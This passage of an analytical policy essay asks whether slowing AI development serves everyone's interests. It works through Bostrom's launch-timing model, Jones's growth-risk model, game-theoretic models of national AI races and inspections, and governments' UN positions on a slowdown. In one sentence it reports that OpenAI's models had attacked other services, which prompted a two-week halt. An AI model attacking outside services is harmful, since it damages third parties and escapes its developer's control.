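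Some rules would also divide closed developers, which keep their models on their own servers, from open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download. A closed developer can obey an order to withdraw a dangerous model, but an open-weight developer can't, because other people already have copies. Makers of AI chips would lose orders if training stopped, but might lose few if a rule delayed only the release of finished models. The chipmakers' other customers, such as laboratories that use the same chips for weather forecasts, could pay less if AI companies bought fewer chips.

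### Do AI companies support rules in order to hurt their rivals?

When the head of a leading AI company calls for a slowdown, critics can reply that the company wants to protect its position. For example, a leader might gladly pay $50 million per model for the safety test in the table if the cost drove its competitors out of business.

This motive would not show that the rule is wrong. A dairy that sells clean milk profits from a law against contaminated milk, but the law also protects people who drink milk. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw their models would help companies that keep their models closed, but it could be justified if published models were dangerous enough. The case for the rule depends on how large the danger is and whether a less restrictive rule would work as well.

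A company's motive for supporting a rule affects how much we can learn from its support. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that AI is dangerous enough to justify the rule. A company that would profit from the rule either way might have a 90% chance of supporting it if AI is that dangerous and an 80% chance if it is not. Its support would raise our estimate only to 53%. A company that would lose money under the rule might have a 60% chance of supporting it if AI is that dangerous and a 10% chance if it is not. Its support would raise our estimate to 86%.

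The same caution applies to political spending. A company that pays to defeat a safety law probably expects the law to reduce its profits, but either a good law or a bad one might do that. Spending in favor of a law is stronger evidence of danger if the law would cost the company more than it would cost its rivals.

A company can also slow down without asking for a rule. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer gave its competitors time to catch up, so OpenAI can't have done it to burden them. The halt is some evidence that OpenAI saw a real danger, but its models had attacked other services, and the company may also have feared lawsuits and losing customers.

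## Does a risk of human extinction give everyone alive the same interest in delay?

If releasing an AI system today would certainly kill everyone, and a delay would prevent that, then delay would be the correct option for all living people, whatever their job, wealth or age. This includes the owners of the company that built the system. A vote on the delay would then meet the jury theorem's requirement of a common interest.

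The argument is weaker when the catastrophe is only a possibility. People then have to compare a risk now with a smaller risk later, and waiting harms some of them more than others. If advanced AI could cure the diseases of old age, a ten-year delay would do little harm to a healthy student, but her grandfather could die before the cures arrived.

### Now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, here stresses that the alternative is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the decision. This sets aside any conflict between living people and future generations, so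 the paper is a useful test of whether the living share an interest in delay.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone with a constant yearly death rate of m lives another 1/m years on average, which here is about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

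(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. A person can then expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − x)q1/m1 with one, so launching is better when

x < 1 − q0m1/(q1m0).

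With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, this gives 97% again. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would be 33%.

The same formula gives limits for people of different ages. At current American death rates, a 25-year-old has about 55 years left and an 80-year-old about 9. If both would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch, their limits are 96% and 99%, so they would disagree only about extremely dangerous launches. If success added 20 years to each life, the limits would be 27% and 68%, so only the 80-year-old would accept a 50% risk.

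### Choosing a date

In practice, people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The delay that gives the average person the longest expected life is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The table gives the best delay in years, calculated from this formula with Bostrom's death rates.

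| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The middle column shows that an early launch makes sense when safety research reduces the risk very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and when it reduces the risk very quickly, because a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and the pace of progress is between these extremes.

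Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about the distant future, life after a successful launch may be better than life today, and an extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. The next table adds these one at a time for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay | Risk at launch |
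|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | About 8.5 years | 21% |

Discounting future years favors a longer delay because it reduces the value of the long life that a launch could bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count for about 33 years and 40 years count for about 18. If life after the launch would be better, people lose more by waiting. If each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, people are more cautious, just as few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a moderate rate of diminishing value from research on how people value their health. At that rate, without discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years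 instead of 35 times.

He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. Under many assumptions, the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release.

All these calculations are for a person with average prospects. Someone who discounts the future more heavily or cares less about a very long life would choose a different date.

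### The same facts, opposite interests

An invented example shows how much age matters. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 10%. Consider a woman who values only the life she would have after a successful launch. If the launch happens now, she has an 80% chance of reaching that life. If it happens in ten years, she has to survive until then as well. With d as her chance of dying in the meantime, she should prefer to wait if

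(1 − d) × 0.9 > 0.8, or d < 1 − 0.8/0.9 ≈ 11%.

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of people out of 100,000 newborns who would reach each age at 2024 death rates. At those rates, 98,541 would reach 25 and 97,329 would reach 35, so a 25-year-old has a 1.2% chance of dying within ten years. The table shows the results for three ages.

| Age now | Chance of dying within ten years | Chance of reaching the new life if launch is now | Chance if launch is in ten years |
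|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.2% | 80% | 89% |
| 60 | 11.9% | 80% | 79% |
| 80 | 56% | 80% | 39% |

The 25-year-old should want to wait, the 80-year-old should want to launch now, and the 60-year-old has almost no reason to prefer either. Their best options differ even though all three would die in a catastrophe and they agree about the risk, how quickly it will fall and what success would bring.

The dividing line varies by sex and ethnic group. At the 2022 death rates in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, it is about age 54 for American men and 61 for American women. A husband and wife who are both 58 would therefore have opposite interests, since he has a 14% chance of dying within ten years and she has a 9% chance. Differences between ethnic groups are larger. In the figures from Arias and colleagues, the line is in the early forties for American Indian and Alaska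 Native men and almost 70 for Asian women.

The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so the delay in this example is in most people's interest. But the people it harms lose much more than the others gain. Waiting reduces the 80-year-old's chance of reaching the new life by 41 percentage points and raises the 25-year-old's by 9. A majority could therefore vote for delay even when it does more harm than good overall.

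Bostrom describes how the launch could be postponed repeatedly. If the people who control it are always young and healthy enough to benefit from waiting, one group may postpone it, and another such group may do the same when the new date arrives.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom draws the same conclusion about age and extends it to health and wealth. In his analysis, sick people resemble the old because they may not survive a delay. Poor and miserable people have reason to want an early launch because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

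Under the formula for launching now or never, people whose lives are worse now can gain from launching at a higher risk of extinction. Suppose two people each have 40 years left and would have 60 after a successful launch. If success would make one person's life twice as good, she gains from launching at any risk below 67%. If it would make the other's life five times as good, because it is so bad now, he gains at any risk below 87%.

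Bostrom finds that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left to live, and so less time to wait, than the average person in a rich country. People in poor countries are younger on average, but the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, outweighs the difference in age.

He warns that people's stated opinions may not match these interests. An old person may think AI is more dangerous than a young person does, may care about a grandchild, or may be unwilling to admit wanting a risky launch.

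Many theories of public policy are prioritarian, meaning that they give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this weighting shortens the best delay, because those who gain from an early launch are mostly worse off. The weighting is separate from the diminishing value of extra years. A sick person might gain more than a healthy one from another year of life, but even if they gained equally, a prioritarian would give the sick person's gain more weight.

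### Is an 80-year-old worse off than a 25-year-old?

The 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. Whether prioritarian weighting favors her depends on which of these facts counts, and Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes someone better off | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|
| More years still to live | Shorter, because the old count as worse off |
| More years already lived | Pushes toward longer, because the young count as worse off |
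| A longer life in total | Shorter in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little benefit from living longer | Significantly longer |

He rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less time.

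The third answer gives the two patients equal claims. In rich countries, it also tends to favor older people over the young, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and therefore longer total lives. Bostrom estimates that total life expectancy is shortest for people aged around 80, because people who are much older have already outlived most of their generation.

The fourth answer, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, reverses the case for speed. If a life is complete at about 70, centuries of extra life are worth little, so a successful launch brings less benefit. The 80-year-old has already had her full life, so she would lose little from a failed launch. The young would count as the worse off, and they have much more at stake because a failed launch would kill them before their lives were complete.

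Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness, pain and loneliness that often come with it. A person restored to health, with friends who could also expect to live for centuries, would have no obvious reason to stop valuing life at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their remaining time, but weaker evidence about whether they would value another thousand years or would risk everyone's life to get them.

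### Grandparents and grandchildren

An old person might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and would accept an earlier launch for their sake. He expects these effects to roughly cancel on average. Under prioritarian weighting, he thinks the effects might slightly favor a longer delay, because the extra weight given to the old would also benefit the younger people whom the old care about.

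In the invented example above, however, they do not cancel out. The delay lowers the 80-year-old's chances by 41 points and raises her 25-year-old grandson's by 9, so she would have to value his chances more than four times as much as her own to prefer waiting. He would prefer to launch now if he valued her chances at more than 22% of his own. If each valued the other's chances as much as their own, both would prefer to launch now. If she had five grandchildren of his age and valued each as much as herself, they would all agree to wait.

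### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In Bostrom's model, most of the benefit comes from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with economic growth instead. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, with a probability δ of human extinction each year. It is worth continuing as long as

δ · v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) · c).

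Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the benefit of a year of life at that level, and u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. How quickly this happens depends on a number γ. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half its previous value if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

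Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and has a 1% yearly risk of causing extinction. People should use it until v(c) reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years and makes them 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use AI at all in either case, because a year of life is already worth too much to justify the risk.

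Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, or makes everyone infinitely rich at once. It may also halve the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
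| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the benefit of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 for the average American today. That person's benefit is therefore 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Jones (2025) explains that people with high living standards have little use for a fourth flat-screen television but would like more years to enjoy what they have.

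Longer lives do not lose value in the same way. A medicine that lowers someone's risk of dying of cancer offsets an equal increase in their risk of dying because of AI. This is why halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk so much, and why Jones's results are closer to Bostrom's if AI improves medicine.

Jones also concludes that rich and poor people will feel very differently about AI. The formula 7 − 1/c gives a rough idea of the difference if we assume that AI offers everyone unlimited wealth at once and ignore the growth that would happen without it. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a benefit of 5, which unlimited wealth would raise to 7, so they would gain from the gamble at any risk below 2/7, or 29%. The limit is 14% for the average American and 7% for someone who consumes twice as much. A 10% risk would be worth taking for the average American and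 the poorer person, but too high for the richer one.

By this reasoning, the wealthy owners of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than other people. They may also expect profits and fame that his model leaves out.

### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and measures their well-being instead of asking what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and thinks it would be paternalistic to tell them they are confused and proceed anyway. He also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

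Requiring majority consent would be a serious safeguard against a few companies risking everyone's life, but it would not remove the conflict between old and young. In the invented example, a majority who judged their own interests correctly would refuse to launch now, and the 80-year-old would be harmed by a delay she had not consented to.

Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defense, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry toward superintelligence, and the retreat would be to say that Bostrom has only worked out what follows from one moral view.

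Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, so that people lose patience before it would be most useful, or it could push research into secret military programs. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in AI afterward. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is less worried about a leading company using its head start for extra safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But his abstract presents the comparison with surgery as a fact about superintelligence, without saying that it depends on the person-affecting view, so Haggstrom's complaint about the framing has some merit.

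In an online discussion with Bostrom, several readers similarly objected that people alive today care about the future of humanity, and that a calculation indifferent to extinction after their deaths does not represent their interests. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complete view and is worth studying separately. He added that governments act more as if they were serving their current citizens than all possible future people.

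Another reader pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. The simplest model then gives a 97% risk of killing everyone the same value as the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second choice monstrous, and the first seems even worse to anyone who wants humanity to survive. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure describes when life expectancy rises and does not mean that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing some people to benefit others creates extreme inequality, which his simplest model ignores. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own work and notes that many people's instinct to treat the two cases differently could justify more caution.

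Some readers asked who would receive the longer lives. Bostrom assumes that everyone would, and he leaves aside the possibility that some countries or investors will benefit more than others. The claim that poor people should want an early launch depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a poor person has 40 years left and only a 10% chance of receiving the life-extending treatments after a successful launch. The highest risk of extinction at which she would gain from the launch falls from 97% to 77%. If she would never receive the treatments and her life would not otherwise improve, no risk would be worth taking. The owners of AI companies could then have a stronger interest in speed than the poor do.

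### When do the old and the young agree?

People can share a risk without sharing an interest in when to take it. But the conflict over timing is sometimes small, because a delay that makes AI much safer can benefit nearly everyone. If a delay reduces the risk of extinction from x0 to x1, the woman in the invented example should prefer to wait if her chance of dying during it is below

(x0 − x1)/(1 − x1).

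The table applies this to different delays, again for people who value only the life after a successful launch.

| Delay | Risk of extinction | Wait if chance of dying is below | Better for the 25-year-old | Better for the 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Falls from 20% to 10% | 11% | Wait | Launch now |
| 1 year | Falls from 20% to 10% | 11% | Wait | Wait |
| 10 years | Falls from 80% to 10% | 78% | Wait | Wait |
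| 10 years | Falls from 20% to 19.5% | 0.6% | Launch now | Launch now |

In the second row, waiting is better even for most people in their early eighties, because an 80-year-old has only about a 5% chance of dying within a year. A short pause with rapid safety progress could therefore be in nearly everyone's interest. A longer delay could be too, if an immediate launch would very probably kill everyone. In the last row, the delay achieves so little that both people are better off without it. The conflict is greatest for long delays that improve safety moderately.

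Other medical progress could also bring the interests of the old and the young closer together. If new treatments reduced the 80-year-old's chance of dying within ten years from 56% to below 11%, she too would gain from waiting. Bostrom finds that a large fall in ordinary death rates lengthens the best delay, though often only modestly when people discount the future at 3% a year. When some readers criticized him for not estimating how likely such a fall is, he replied that faster progress in longevity medicine would be welcome but that it has been slow so far. The conflict would also shrink if superintelligence could not extend life, since the old would then lose much less by waiting.

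Concern for humanity's survival can have a similar effect. Suppose the 80-year-old also cares whether humanity survives the launch. The ten-year delay raises the chance that it does from 80% to 90%, but lowers her own chance of reaching the new life by 41 points. She would prefer to wait if humanity's survival mattered to her more than about four times as much as that life. Many grandparents might feel this way, but they would still be sacrificing some of their own chance at the new life.

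Safety spending avoids much of this conflict because it can reduce the risk without postponing the benefits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that Americans should be willing to pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. If that risk were spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5% of national income a year, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The 25-year-old and the 80-year-old would both gain from a safer launch on any given date, although they might still disagree about who should pay for the added safety.

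## Do countries share an interest in slowing AI?

A government that refuses to slow AI may want every country to slow down but expect its rivals to cheat, or it may think it would be worse off even if everyone complied. Good inspections could address the first concern but not the second. Either concern can lead to a race, so we can't tell from the race alone whether countries share an interest in stopping it.

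### Two ways to end up in a race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. The table shows a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

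If country B slows AI, country A gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

The countries in the next table are in distributive conflict because a joint slowdown would preserve A's lead, and B wants to catch up.

| | B slows | B continues |
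|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

B again does better by continuing, whatever A does, and A's best response is to continue too. Each gets 2, as before. But a treaty that slowed both countries would now raise A's payoff to 4 and lower B's to 1, so B would reject it even if it trusted A completely.

Suppose the two countries vote on a perfectly enforced treaty. The treaty is the correct option for both in the first table, as the jury theorem requires, but only for A in the second. The choice on the ballot also matters. If each country in the first table held its own vote on whether to slow down alone, continuing would be the correct option in both, and well-informed voters would choose the race they all want to avoid.

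### When would a moratorium serve both countries?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, a leader and a follower each decide once whether to pause or race. If a country that paused reaches superintelligence first, it does so safely. A country that races is more likely to win, but its victory causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

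A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries C. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s = 0.85 is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe.

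Let L be a country's probability of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the country should pause too when

C ≥ W · L · (1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ s · W · L · (e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

The table uses these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Losing is then worth 0, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it.

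| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | C of 1.6 or more | C of 8.9 or more |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | C of 1.4 or more |
| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | C of 3.6 or more | C of 16.4 or more |

Two equal rivals both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. With unequal rivals, the leader pauses alone when C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and the follower uses the pause to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 3.6, both pause.

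A moratorium is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty about the technology is greater. If σ is 0.2, the limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a country's chances by less.

In the model, countries' shared interest in avoiding a race is largely an assumption. If both countries pause instead of racing, each keeps the same chance of winning and the risk disappears, so a joint pause is better for both at any positive C. The model leaves out the downsides of waiting, such as lost economic growth or delayed medical treatments, which could make a country prefer the race.

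Even so, the two countries can disagree about a treaty if the alternative is not a race. Suppose C is 2 and the rivals are unequal, so that without a treaty the leader would pause alone. A treaty that also made the follower pause would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.51 to 0.88 but lower the follower's from 0.21 to 0.12, so the leader should vote for it and the follower against it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence comes from American polls, including one from 2025 in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, a stable moratorium also depends on how Chinese leaders judge the danger, which these polls don't measure. The model also represents each country as a single decision-maker,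 although a government that faces an election may choose differently from one that plans for decades.

### Why each country still gains from secret progress

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals could sustain a pause if either might secretly break it. The table shows one country's payoffs in his main example, before subtracting the cost of inspections.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
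|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In Gan's model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Survival has a value of 1 and strategic control over AI has a value of 4, which the countries share equally unless only one of them advances. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A country that successfully advances in secret while the other pauses doubles the risk of catastrophe but gains all of the control instead of half, so its payoff is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

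Gan also simulates what happens if the leader pauses alone. The follower starts six months behind but takes 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less and less to copy once the leader stops. The leader can therefore pause for up to a year without falling behind, though a full year would use up its lead.

A joint pause can last longer than a unilateral one. If safety research continues, a 24-month joint pause reduces the probability of catastrophe in the simulation from 80% to 7%, assuming the danger ends when the first country finishes developing advanced AI. If the second country's program remains dangerous until it finishes too, the probability with the pause is 79%.

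Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat without catching every violation. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0, the payoff from an open race, if it is. If it is caught in time 32% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

But the time available to catch a cheater shrinks during the pause. Countries keep adding computer chips, so a secret program that starts later progresses faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspections must therefore become more intensive and more expensive. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, they cost more than the 1.5 units that each country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to 31.8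 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at Gan's main estimate of inspection costs. He chose the values of survival and control for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Still, the example shows how two countries that would both benefit from a pause could rationally let it end because inspections cost too much.

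Gan assumes that a pause leaves each country with the same share of control as it would have in an open race. If a pause instead froze the follower's share at 5%, while a race would give it half, the pause would be worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.05 × 4) − 0.2 = 0.88 to the follower, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The leader would get 4.12 from the pause. Even free and perfect inspections would not persuade the follower to pause, because the countries would be in distributive conflict.

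### Is a race worse even for the likely winner?

Dasdan argues that restraint would be better than a race for every country, including the one most likely to win. An AI catastrophe would harm the winner too. Nobody can be sure who will win, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 when it matched leading models with far fewer resources. A victory might also be temporary, since rivals could copy, steal or independently develop the technology.

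These points make racing less attractive, but they don't prove that restraint is better for everyone. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −10, and sharing the benefits under a treaty is worth 4. If a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe and the country otherwise wins with probability w, it should prefer the race when

0.85 × 10w − 0.15 × 10 > 4,

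which means w must be above about 65%. A country with an 80% chance of winning would therefore gain from the race, while its rival would gain from the treaty. If the risk of catastrophe were 40%, even a certain winner would prefer the treaty.

Two equal rivals could also misjudge their interests. If each believed it had a 70% chance of winning, both would choose to race, although at their actual chance of 50% both would gain from the treaty. Better information could correct that mistake, but a country that really had an 80% chance would still choose to race.

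Dasdan acknowledges that his argument holds only if the danger is large and governments take it seriously. If they ignore it, he thinks they would still lose from a race because they would duplicate research and overpay for talent and equipment. But a likely winner might think dominance was worth that waste.

Dasdan also maintains that each country would do best by accelerating whatever the others do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger can be large enough to make a country expect to end up worse off even if it wins, because such a country has a reason to stop when its rivals stop. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough danger makes a race undesirable and removes the temptation to start one.

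### Countries without leading AI companies

Most countries have no company that could win the AI race, but a decision to slow AI would still affect them. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of several AI companies supported a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to "pace the frontier" until safety work and oversight catch up. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) shows that governments at the UN that month disagreed about whether they wanted a slowdown.

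| Country | Position at the UN, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | Refuses to surrender its "technological future to paranoia" and expects benefits for health, farming and education |
| Pakistan | Takes calls for a slower pace seriously, but says pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
| Barbados | Wants every state to have had a chance to shape the rules |
| India | Defends each nation's right to develop its own models |
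| Bangladesh | Wants technology transfer and affordable access |
| Argentina | Opposes regulating AI preemptively |

Wealth only partly explains the division between countries. Finland and Norway, which are rich but have no leading AI company, launched an appeal for independent evaluation and testing before release, and 22 leaders supported it at the launch. The poorer countries' concerns were not new. A year earlier, Pakistan's defense minister had told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", as reported in Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

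One argument against delay is that it withholds growth and medicine from the people who need them most. In a hypothetical country of 50 million people where better AI would save 10,000 lives a year, a three-year delay would lead to 30,000 more deaths. But if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths in that country than it caused. A government that rejects the delay might think the reduction in risk is smaller than that, which is a factual disagreement that evidence could settle, or it might give a great deal of weight to economic growth.

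Poor countries can also object to a fast pace, because it exposes them to a risk they did not choose. Suppose a catastrophe would cost every country 100 units, while successful AI development would bring 10 units to a country with leading AI companies and 1 unit to a country that buys its AI from abroad. Development is worth the risk for the first country if the chance of catastrophe is below 9%, and for the second only if it is below 1%. At a 5% risk, they have opposite interests. But if new medicines made AI worth 20 units to the second country, it would accept a risk of up to 17%, which is more than the first country would accept. The second country's interest in slowing AI therefore depends heavily on how countries share the gains.

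Some of the conflict disappears if a slowdown applies only to the most capable new systems. A clinic in Nigeria could start using existing models while developers in California paused work on better ones. At a UN summit in Barbados in November, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI was in some ways moving too fast for safety but needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. These two goals are compatible, though Microsoft would profit from the spread. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) also reports that existing models perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Some countries may therefore need new models to benefit fully.

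A strict treaty could make such models harder to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and requiring permission for those above 10^22. Anyone keeping more than 16 top AI chips together, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to do so in a monitored facility. The United States and China would initially make up the council governing the agreement. A Nigerian university that wanted to train a large model in local languages might therefore need permission under rules set by two foreign powers, the kind of gatekeeping Pakistan warned about.

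Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must cover every country, because otherwise the next most advanced developer would eventually catch up. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, and they suggest sanctions for some that don't. Explaining the danger could be enough if all countries share an interest in a halt. If some countries would lose from a halt even after they understand the danger, sanctions would make them comply, but they would still be better off with no treaty.

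Governments' statements may not reflect what their citizens want. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries, but they asked about regulating AI rather than slowing it, and an average across the countries can hide differences between them. Asking people in many countries the same questions about delay, their own prospects and the risk of catastrophe would be more useful here.

### The United States and China after the November talks

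The United States and China, the two countries with the most influence over the pace of AI, have not agreed to slow it. When their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

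The United States and China found some common ground. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and Washington was meanwhile strengthening its ban on Chinese companies. In September, the two governments had also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

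These positions are consistent with either payoff table. Trump may think a joint slowdown would be bad for the United States, or he may doubt that China would comply. Xi may fear a catastrophe, or he may expect common rules to restrain American companies more than Chinese ones. Agreeing to keep humans involved in military decisions doesn't show which table is correct, because both countries can do that while developing AI as fast as possible.

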